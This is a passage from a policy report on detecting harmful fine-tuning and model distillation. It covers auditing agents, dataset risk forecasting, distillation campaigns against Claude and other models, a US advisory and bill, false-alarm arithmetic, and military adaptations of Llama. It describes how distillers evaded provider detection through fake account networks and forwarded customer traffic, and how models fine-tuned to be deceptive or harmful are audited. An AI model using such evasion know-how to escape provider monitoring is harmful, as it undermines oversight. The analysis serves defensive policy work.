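Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a broader check of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave an AI agent the training file and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read examples, summarise the whole file, question both models and run safety tests based on what it found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The test set contained eight harmful jobs, all of which had passed content moderation, and five harmless ones, including training on protein data and on Kashmiri text. The agent audited each job 20 times.

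With all its tools, the agent caught the harmful jobs in 56.2% of audits, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 23.1% when it could only read examples from the training file, and 19.4% with only a standard safety test of the finished model. A provider that holds both the data and the model can therefore catch many more harmful jobs by checking both than by checking only one.

These rates are less precise than they look. The 1% false-positive rate is a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, detection fell to 6.2% with the full set of tools, although a smaller set still caught 45.3%. The agent was also looking for models that would comply with harmful requests, so it would probably have given the vehicle model a low score regardless of who had ordered it.

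A provider can also assess a whole dataset before training starts. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a dataset would make a model more deceptive, more inclined to flatter its users or worse in some other way. In their method, an AI agent searches the dataset for harmful patterns, and a second step rates how strongly and how broadly those patterns push a model towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often that behaviour appears after fine-tuning in general and how often the AI model already shows it.

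Given one case in which a failure had appeared and one in which it had not, the method gave the first a higher risk about 80% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Chen and colleagues also asked leading language models directly for a forecast, and the best achieved 65%. The ratings also helped a second AI model find problematic examples that OpenAI's filter had missed. Removing flagged examples often improved models' scores on multiple-choice tests, but it was unclear whether it improved their behavior in open conversation. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, and they predicted how a model would behave rather than what its owner would use it for.

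Checks on the customer fill part of that gap. Tinker's terms require accurate account details and forbid customers from hiding their identity. Customers must also state that they are not on a sanctions list, that no listed party owns half or more of them, and that their purpose does not violate export controls. These claims are self-reported, but a provider can check the sanctions and ownership claims against public lists and company records without opening the training file.

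### Doing the work without a service

This screening is most effective when the provider controls the only copy of the model. If OpenAI refuses to fine-tune GPT-4.1 for a customer, the customer cannot download the model and fine-tune it themselves. A customer who is refused service for an open-weight model can still do so, and loses only the convenience of having someone else run the machines.

In January 2026, the terms of Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, did not let customers download the company's own models unless it agreed in writing. By July the company had released the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on Hugging Face while also offering it for fine-tuning on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A customer whom Tinker turned away could then download Inkling and train it on rented servers or, with enough memory,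 on their own machine. If Tinker had rejected the job after receiving the training data, that data might be the only evidence of the project's purpose that any provider ever held. The terms do not require the company to keep the data or report it to anyone.

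## Distillation seen in usage logs

When a developer distils a model that runs on another company's servers, that company has a record of every question and answer. In 2026, several American AI companies and three US government agencies reported that Chinese companies had been collecting answers in bulk to train their own models.

### From answers to training data

To distil a model, a developer first writes prompts about the skill it wants to copy, such as fixing software bugs. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them. The developer discards poor answers and fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the remaining answers and their prompts.

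The reasoning that leads to an answer can teach a student model more than the answer itself, because it contains steps the student would otherwise have to work out. OpenAI tested this by training the same student model on either a teacher's full reasoning or only a summary and the final answer. The students trained on the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers summaries of the reasoning.

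A teacher model can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning or write practice problems for the student. These requests appear in the same logs, although the student may never be trained to copy the replies.

The teacher model's provider sees the prompts and answers, but the student model's developer does the training later, on its own chips. The provider's logs can therefore show that somebody is collecting answers, but investigators usually have to infer the training from other evidence.

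According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese AI company SenseTime used Anthropic's model Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so some of the training work passed through Anthropic's systems.

### The campaigns Anthropic found in February

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts.

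The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach alone. The campaigns stood out when Anthropic looked at many accounts together. It gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

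High volume and repetition alone are not enough to identify distillation. An insurance company that has Claude summarise every claim also sends the same instructions thousands of times, but normally from its own account. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, which suggested that one organisation controlled them.

Anthropic identified the organisations from internet addresses and from metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

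Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It then compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's published product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. A provider can thus use its usage logs to detect a project early enough for somebody to interrupt it, which is not possible with tests of the finished model.

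The evidence is detailed, but outsiders cannot check most of it because Anthropic published totals, a sample prompt and a description of its methods, but not the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

### How much training 16 million exchanges allow

Anthropic did not give the length of the exchanges. If they averaged 1,250 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 20 billion tokens. Suppose a developer used all of this text once to fully fine-tune a model with 32 billion active parameters, the same number as in run C. The 6ND rule gives:

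6 × (3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

This is about 90 times as much compute as run B, but a quarter of the estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning and about 1/26,000 of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in California's law.

If the model had a trillion parameters in total, the developer would need about 200 H100s to hold it during training. At 20% utilisation, those GPUs could train it on the data from a campaign with 24,000 accounts in about 27 hours, and renting them at the price used for run B would cost about $16,000.

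The length of the exchanges is the weakest part of the estimate, since long programming sessions can contain far more text. If the exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, the same 200 chips would need about nine days, and the run would still be more than 3,000 times below the threshold. The three companies presumably trained separate models on their own shares of the data and probably discarded some of it, which would make each run smaller.

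### Larger campaigns later in the year

Anthropic found more distillation campaigns after February. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published totals for five of them. These totals cover different periods, so the table also gives a daily average.

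| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

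DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic reported in February. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, because the counts include only traffic that Anthropic recognised.

The totals also mix different activities, so an exchange in the table is not necessarily a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Most of Zhipu's requests asked Claude to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected.

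If Alibaba had trained on all 151 million exchanges, at 1,250 tokens each, the run would have taken about 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP under the same assumptions. The 200 H100s would have finished it in less than 11 days.

In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Real customers had written these requests for their own purposes, so many would have looked like ordinary use. A provider therefore has to look beyond the content of individual messages to the network of accounts they came through, which could reveal the forwarding.

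OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a similar attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning that began in early July. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this. Google's public example was much smaller, with just over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

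### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

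Five of the six companies in the advisory also appear in Anthropic's September account, which omits StepFun but includes SenseTime and Xiaomi. The overlap gives the accusations some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the AI companies.

The advisory recommends that providers look for customers who use far more than their subscriptions would normally support, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. It also recommends comparing records across model developers, cloud companies and resellers, because a campaign spread over several services may look small to each of them.

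Another recommendation is for providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. This could harm innocent customers, who can complain if they are wrongly blocked but may never find out that they are receiving slightly worse answers.

Part of the advisory's account is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek used 12 American models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out that July and August, so those two could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy does not disprove the wider accusation, but it makes the advisory weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

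### What the accused say

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. In an April memo, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*). After the September advisory, the Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

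TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when the February accusations appeared. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that, in June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. It also quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who described distillation as a common industry technique and the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

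Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate. AI companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic and the agencies object to collecting answers without permission, on a large scale and through false accounts. Tian's point about the technique is therefore correct but does not answer the accusation of fraud.

### How much distillation explains

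The advisory calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, disagrees, though he supports sanctions against companies that use fraud to collect answers. He argues that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get started on reasoning, but that they also do serious research. He says R1's efficiency gains came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own method for making many AI agents work together. He expects that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

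Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation could produce significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. These experiments support the claim that the data was useful, but they don't show that it accounted for most of any particular Chinese model's ability. Measuring the data's contribution would require training the same model with and without it, and only the accused companies have everything needed to do that.

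Usage logs record how much text left the provider, not what the recipient did with it, so they cannot establish whether the recipient fine-tuned a model on it. EconoTimes similarly notes that the published figures do not measure how much the Chinese AI industry as a whole relies on distillation.

### Detecting a campaign and stopping it

Providers now close accounts more aggressively. OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts in a typical week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network before it acts, because closing accounts one at a time achieves little. Even this may only interrupt a campaign. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

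Anthropic also uses software that looks for requests designed to extract training data, and it may ask suspicious customers to prove their identity. In October it said its new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, according to EconoTimes. Its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but on a service that handled 100 million harmless requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 mistakes a day. The reported reduction depends on Anthropic's ability to recognise distillers, since it cannot count data taken by those it has missed.

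A company can distill a model without querying it by buying other people's conversations with it. SenseTime did this, according to Anthropic. The original users may have been ordinary customers of an app that saved their conversations and sold them. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers such purchases harder to stop than direct campaigns. An investigator would probably need records from the seller or the buyer to discover one.

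### The bill on model extraction

Congress is considering penalties for foreign companies that distil American models without permission. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. Its official title is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), though some accounts use other names.

The bill as introduced calls the offence a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, by getting around access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances, including:

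- the volume, structure, coordination and timing of the queries
- their concentration on particular capabilities
- the coordinated use of several accounts
- a match between the queries and another model's development schedule

These are nearly the same signals that Anthropic described in February. The government could therefore act on usage logs without finding the chips that did the training. The bill sets no minimum amount of compute, whereas the distillation clause that New York removed from its RAISE Act set a minimum of $5 million in compute.

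The State Department would have to identify and publicly list the companies responsible. The government could then freeze their U.S. assets, and a committee would decide whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Model developers could report campaigns voluntarily and in confidence.

Sources disagree about whether the House has passed the bill. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill-tracking page, records a committee vote of 43 to 0 for an amended version and lists the full House vote as pending. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) dates the committee's action to 22 April. In July, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu said the House had passed the bill, while the Center for Data Innovation mentioned only the committee's approval. Huxiu probably mistook the committee vote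 for a House vote. The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it.

The Center for Data Innovation wants changes to protect legitimate research. A separate bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

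A government given new legal powers might not use them. According to Lawfare, the US administration planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List in 2026, but did not follow through.

### Small collections and open-weight teachers

All the campaigns that providers have described were large, but a developer with a narrow aim may need only about 1,000 examples. Two average accounts from the February campaigns would have produced more than that. A thousand programming questions from one paying customer would look like ordinary work, and comparing accounts would not help if the developer used only one.

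A customer's questions might still look unusual if they all concerned the same dangerous subject, but a chemist, a teacher or a company testing the model could also ask many similar questions. A detector sensitive enough to flag every such customer would raise many false alarms, and the provider would still not know which customers planned to train a model on the answers.

Distilling from an open-weight model leaves even less evidence, because a developer can download the model, generate answers and train a student on its own machines, so no outside provider has a log of either step. The Zhejiang University team got 342,000 question-answer pairs about farming from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, more than twice the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. If the team ran R1 on its own servers, DeepSeek would have received none of the queries. H.R. 8283 would not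 apply to this case, because it protects only closed models with American owners.

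## The volume of legitimate fine-tuning and the burden of false alarms

The number of false alarms a detector raises depends on how many legitimate jobs it has to check. There could easily be a million fine-tuning jobs a year, nearly all of them legitimate, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who had done nothing wrong.

### Counting public models

The best public evidence on volume comes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public models there on 28 February 2026. About 734,000 of them were less than six months old, a rate of about 1.5 million new models a year. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 3,030,698 created by 2 September 2026, so the total grew by only about 361,000 in those six months, or about 700,000 a year. Deletions probably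 explain part of the difference, because they reduce the growth in the total, and the two teams may also have counted slightly differently.

Many of these models did not come from an adaptation run. An entry on the site can be a new model, a fine-tuned one, an adapter or a compressed copy that nobody has trained further. Uploaders can record which model they started from, and Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They found 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. This undercounts fine-tuning because it leaves out adapters and fine-tuned models whose uploaders did not name the original. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters on the site at hundreds of thousands.

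People adapt Alibaba's Qwen models more than any other family. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Other counts for Qwen differ widely. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derived models, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba claims over 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

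*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a stricter definition. It tracked about 1,500 important open language models and counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, excluding compressed copies for home computers. By February 2026, Qwen accounted for 69% of new fine-tunes and adapters, up from 1% two years earlier, and Meta accounted for 11%. Rankings of individual models differ. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had the most public LoRAs in the survey for *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, and FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most recorded descendants of all kinds in 2025.

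According to Hugging Face's August report, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day, or about 70,000 a year. If Qwen's share is 69%, people publish around 100,000 adapted language models a year. This estimate mixes two definitions, so it could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

### What public counts miss

A company that fine-tunes a model to answer its customers has no reason to publish the result. Models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service never reach Hugging Face, because customers cannot download them. Hosted services do not seem to publish how many fine-tuning jobs they run, so outsiders cannot include those jobs in a total count.

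The count of published models also leaves out failed and repeated runs. If each of the 100,000 published models took ten runs, the total would be a million runs a year. At 40 runs each, roughly the number it took to produce FitzGerald and colleagues' military model, it would be four million.

Other errors make the count too high. One person may upload the same model in several formats, and Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam. A million jobs a year is a reasonable round number for an example, and it is more likely too low than too high.

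Monitoring only popular models would reduce the work but miss most adapted models, which attract little attention. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that only 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads. Someone who trains a model for a prohibited purpose may not want anyone else to download it.

### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

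Suppose that 100 of the million jobs are prohibited, and that a detector identifies prohibited jobs as accurately as Rahman and Tajdari's detector identifies training, with a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%.

- The detector flags 98.9% of the 100 prohibited jobs, which is 99 jobs.
- It also flags 3.06% of the 999,900 permitted jobs, which is 30,597 jobs.

It therefore raises about 30,700 alarms, of which about one in 310 is correct. If each alarm took an investigator one working day, the authority would need about 140 full-time investigators to find 99 prohibited jobs.

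Statisticians call the share of prohibited jobs in the whole pool the base rate. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is very small, the result is close to r × p / f. Improving recall hardly helps, since a detector that caught all 100 prohibited jobs would still be right only once in 307 alarms. The false-positive rate matters much more. It would have to fall to about 0.09%, a 34-fold improvement, for one alarm in ten to be right, and to about 0.01% for half of alarms to be right.

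In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of the detector's positive results were correct. That figure depends on the mix of work they chose, in which most runs were training. It would not hold in a search for something that makes up 0.01% of jobs.

The figure of 100 prohibited jobs is a guess, and the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on it. One alarm in 32 would be correct if there were 1,000 prohibited jobs, but only about one in 3,100 if there were ten.

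The example also treats 3.06% as the error rate for a whole job, whereas Rahman and Tajdari measured it for half-minute windows. Run A lasts for 160 windows. If errors were independent and a single flagged window raised an alarm, 99% of permitted jobs of that length would trigger one. An authority would sensibly wait for many flagged windows, which would remove most random errors but not those that recur because some kinds of permitted work resemble prohibited work.

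An authority can also require stronger evidence before a detector raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's software produces a probability, and they expect a regulator to set a low threshold for an alarm and a cloud company to set a higher one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that flag people who match a set number of suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches cuts false alarms very quickly, but beyond a certain point it also misses many real targets.

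Summary scores can hide differences in false-positive rates. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of how well language models spot disloyal employees in simulated company records, two models had the same overall score of 0.80, but one had a false-positive rate of 2.1% and referred three people for investigation, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and referred 41.

### Existing detectors in the same example

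The example overstates what monitoring can currently do, because nobody has built a detector of prohibited purpose. An authority using the existing detector of training would flag about 989,000 of the million jobs, and one alarm in 10,000 would be correct. Every job in the pool is training, so the detector would be no more accurate than picking jobs at random.

The closest thing to a purpose detector is Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which has a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On a million jobs, 100 of them prohibited, it would find 56 of the prohibited jobs and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 179 would be correct. That estimate is optimistic, because the agent looks for models that comply with harmful requests, and many prohibited models might not do so.

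### How banks handle the same problem

American banks have long searched for rare crimes among many ordinary payments. When a payment looks wrong, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million of these reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. This rule works like a compute threshold, since anything above $10,000 in a day requires a report, whatever the money is for.

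Few suspicious-activity reports lead directly to a case. FinCEN lists five FBI programmes whose subjects appeared in about 20,100 of the year's reports, or roughly one in 240. This is close to the one in 310 in the example, but the ratios measure different things. An FBI subject may be innocent, and 464 agencies can search the reports, so other investigators may have used some that the FBI did not.

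FinCEN gives no figure for the system's cost. If each suspicious-activity report took two hours to research and write, 4.8 million would require more than 5,000 full-time employees. The 30,700 alarms in the example are few by comparison, so a government could afford to investigate them if it thought the prohibited models were dangerous enough.

However, the bank reports are useful mainly as an archive. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in 2025 started from a filing with FinCEN, but 88.6% concerned a person who already appeared in one. Investigators usually had a suspect first and then looked up the reports. They can also send names to the banks. In 2025 they submitted the names of 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive responses.

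Cloud companies could answer similar requests from their customer records, as long as they had checked who the customer was. An alarm from a chip is less useful for this purpose because it gives only a machine and a time, while a bank's report includes a name, an amount and an explanation of what looked suspicious. Money laundering also tends to require repeated payments, so a bank that misses one may notice the next, whereas a prohibited fine-tuning run may happen only once.

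### Shrinking the pool

An authority could run its detector only on jobs that involve certain customers, large models, sensitive kinds of data or many chips. Suppose it checks only jobs that train models above 30 billion parameters for customers whom the provider cannot match to a registered company or university. Suppose also that this filter leaves 2% of the permitted jobs, about 20,000, and 80 of the 100 prohibited ones to check.

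The hypothetical detector would then flag 79 prohibited jobs and 612 permitted ones, so about one alarm in nine would be correct. The work would require three investigators instead of 140, but the authority would miss 21 prohibited jobs instead of one.

The result depends heavily on how many prohibited jobs stay in the pool. The filters in this table all remove 98% of permitted jobs:

| Prohibited jobs left in the pool | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
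|---|---|---|---|
| 100, with no filter | 99 | 30,597 | 1 in 310 |
| 80 | 79 | 612 | 1 in 9 |
| 50 | 49 | 612 | 1 in 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 612 | 1 in 63 |
| 2 | 2 | 612 | 1 in 310 |

In the last row, the filter removes prohibited and permitted jobs at the same rate, so it saves work without making each alarm more reliable.

Developers who know about a filter can try to avoid it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a rational violator chooses the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest one. If a filter ignores models below a certain size, developers can avoid review by using a smaller model, provided it is good enough. Ignoring models below 10 billion parameters would exclude a lot of permitted work from review, since they account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. But it would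 also exclude the work of the farming team and the Korean military team, which both used a model of that size. A filter based on chip count has the same problem, because developers can use fewer chips for longer.

Filters by customer are harder to avoid than filters by model size, because using a false identity takes more effort than using a smaller model. Filters by data type could be the most precise, since the data most closely reflects the purpose of the job, but they work only where a provider receives the data.

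### Random audits

Random audits don't require a detector that can tell what a job is for. Auditors pick jobs by lottery, ask the customer what each one was for and examine the data. With 10,000 audits a year, each of the million jobs has a 1% chance of selection. On average, the auditors would find only one of the 100 prohibited jobs.

Such audits are meant to deter violations. Each run has a 1% chance of being audited, so a developer who makes 40 runs for one project has a 33% chance of facing at least one audit. For a violation that takes a single run, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the expected gain to make it unprofitable. A penalty that large could deter an established company, but probably not someone using a false name and a prepaid card.

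Purely random audits also measure small groups poorly. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, describes a system that failed in 15% of cases from a group that made up 1% of the total. In the paper's simulations, an audit of 1,600 random cases almost always approved the system. A guarantee about the group would require auditing 312 of its cases, and it would take 31,200 randomly chosen cases to include that many.

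Auditors can solve this by sampling risky groups more heavily. If they used all 10,000 audits on the filtered pool described above, they would examine about half of it and find around 40 prohibited jobs instead of one. This assumes that auditors recognise a prohibited job when they see its data. A small random sample of the jobs outside the pool would still be worthwhile, so that the developers running them could not count on being ignored.

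Auditors need a list of jobs to choose from. A hosted service has one, but a company that rents out machines knows only that customers used its chips. A cloud company could use an existing training detector to list the rentals that probably involved training, and auditors could draw their sample from that list. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, they would waste some audits, but the errors would not cast suspicion on anyone. The list would not include training on privately owned machines.

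### Who pays for false alarms

Developers who run many experiments would face the most false alarms. If each permitted job independently had a 3.06% chance of triggering a false alarm, a project with 40 jobs would have a 71% chance of at least one. In practice the errors would cluster, so some projects would face repeated alarms and others none.

Investigators have to look at the data to follow up an alarm about a job's purpose, so chip monitoring protects privacy only until that point. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on clinical notes, the investigator may have to read patients' records to establish that nothing was wrong. In the unfiltered example, more than 30,000 permitted jobs a year could face this kind of inspection.

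Companies have a similar concern about trade secrets. Anyone can download a model such as Qwen, so a company's advantage often lies in its training examples, such as years of engineers' repair notes. The company would not want to show these to a cloud provider that also sells AI models, or to inspectors from a rival country. An auditor could work on the company's premises and report only a conclusion, but that makes each audit slower and more expensive.

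Small developers would find the fixed costs hardest to bear. Answering questions about a job could take a day, even though run B costs only $90 and run A about 60 cents. A large company can give the task to its legal department, but much of the activity on open models comes from people who don't have a legal department. According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

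Asking developers to describe their purpose in advance would reduce the number of questions, but current habits suggest that many descriptions would contain little detail. Laufer and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivative models have text marked as automatically generated. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million descriptions, a million discussions and 73 million change notes on Hugging Face and found only about 1,500 that mentioned the EU's AI Act. So few mentions suggest that a new duty to declare every adaptation run would apply to a very large number of people who have never dealt with AI regulation. They do not suggest that uploaders are breaking the act, since most probably have no duties under it.

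## How known adapted models came to light

Outsiders know about several adapted models built for military use, mostly because reporters and researchers read academic papers and procurement notices that the developers or buyers had published. Tests can also identify the base model that a suspicious model came from, but they require a copy of the suspicious model or at least the ability to send it questions.

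### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is a model for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, traced it to an academic paper by six Chinese researchers. Two of their three institutions belonged to the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army. The team started with a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and trained it on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them once anyone could download the model.

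It is unclear from published accounts which version of Llama it was. Reuters identified it as Llama 2. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, also mentions Llama 2, but the release date it gives (early 2023) and the amount of training text (one trillion tokens) fit the first Llama.

Reuters could not confirm how much computing power the team had, but the dataset allows a rough estimate of how much computation the training needed. Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper when describing LoRA, so the team probably trained an adapter. If each record contained 500 tokens, one pass over the data would take about 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a sixteenth of run B. One H100 at 40% utilisation would finish in under two hours, for about $5.

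Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called the dataset "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used for most models, and questioned what the team had achieved. The comparison is misleading because those trillions of tokens are for pre-training, which Meta had already done. Her doubt about the results is fairer. The team reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama-based model, on two measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, but training on similar dialogues could raise those scores without making the answers more accurate.

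### Other military papers

Cheung found more Llama projects in Chinese journals and conference papers. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and raised their score in a simulation by 25–31%. A team from the arms manufacturer NORINCO described training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in combat exercises. That model is the same size as the one in run B.

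AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) covers a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, most of which Cheung had also analysed. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 describe training a model to summarise computer code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. This model could run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI may have logged the requests, but the case became public through the paper.

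*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) adds that the unit's researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the two models' summaries. But even a published paper can leave basic facts unclear. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyberwarfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

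Reuters also reported that researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a model that monitors social media. This case is hard to check because Cheung's reference for it gives the title of a paper on a different subject.

### Procurement notices and company statements

Armed forces also reveal their plans when they look for suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a request from May 2025 in which a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s, the same hardware as in run B. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B for electromagnetic and infrared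 modelling.

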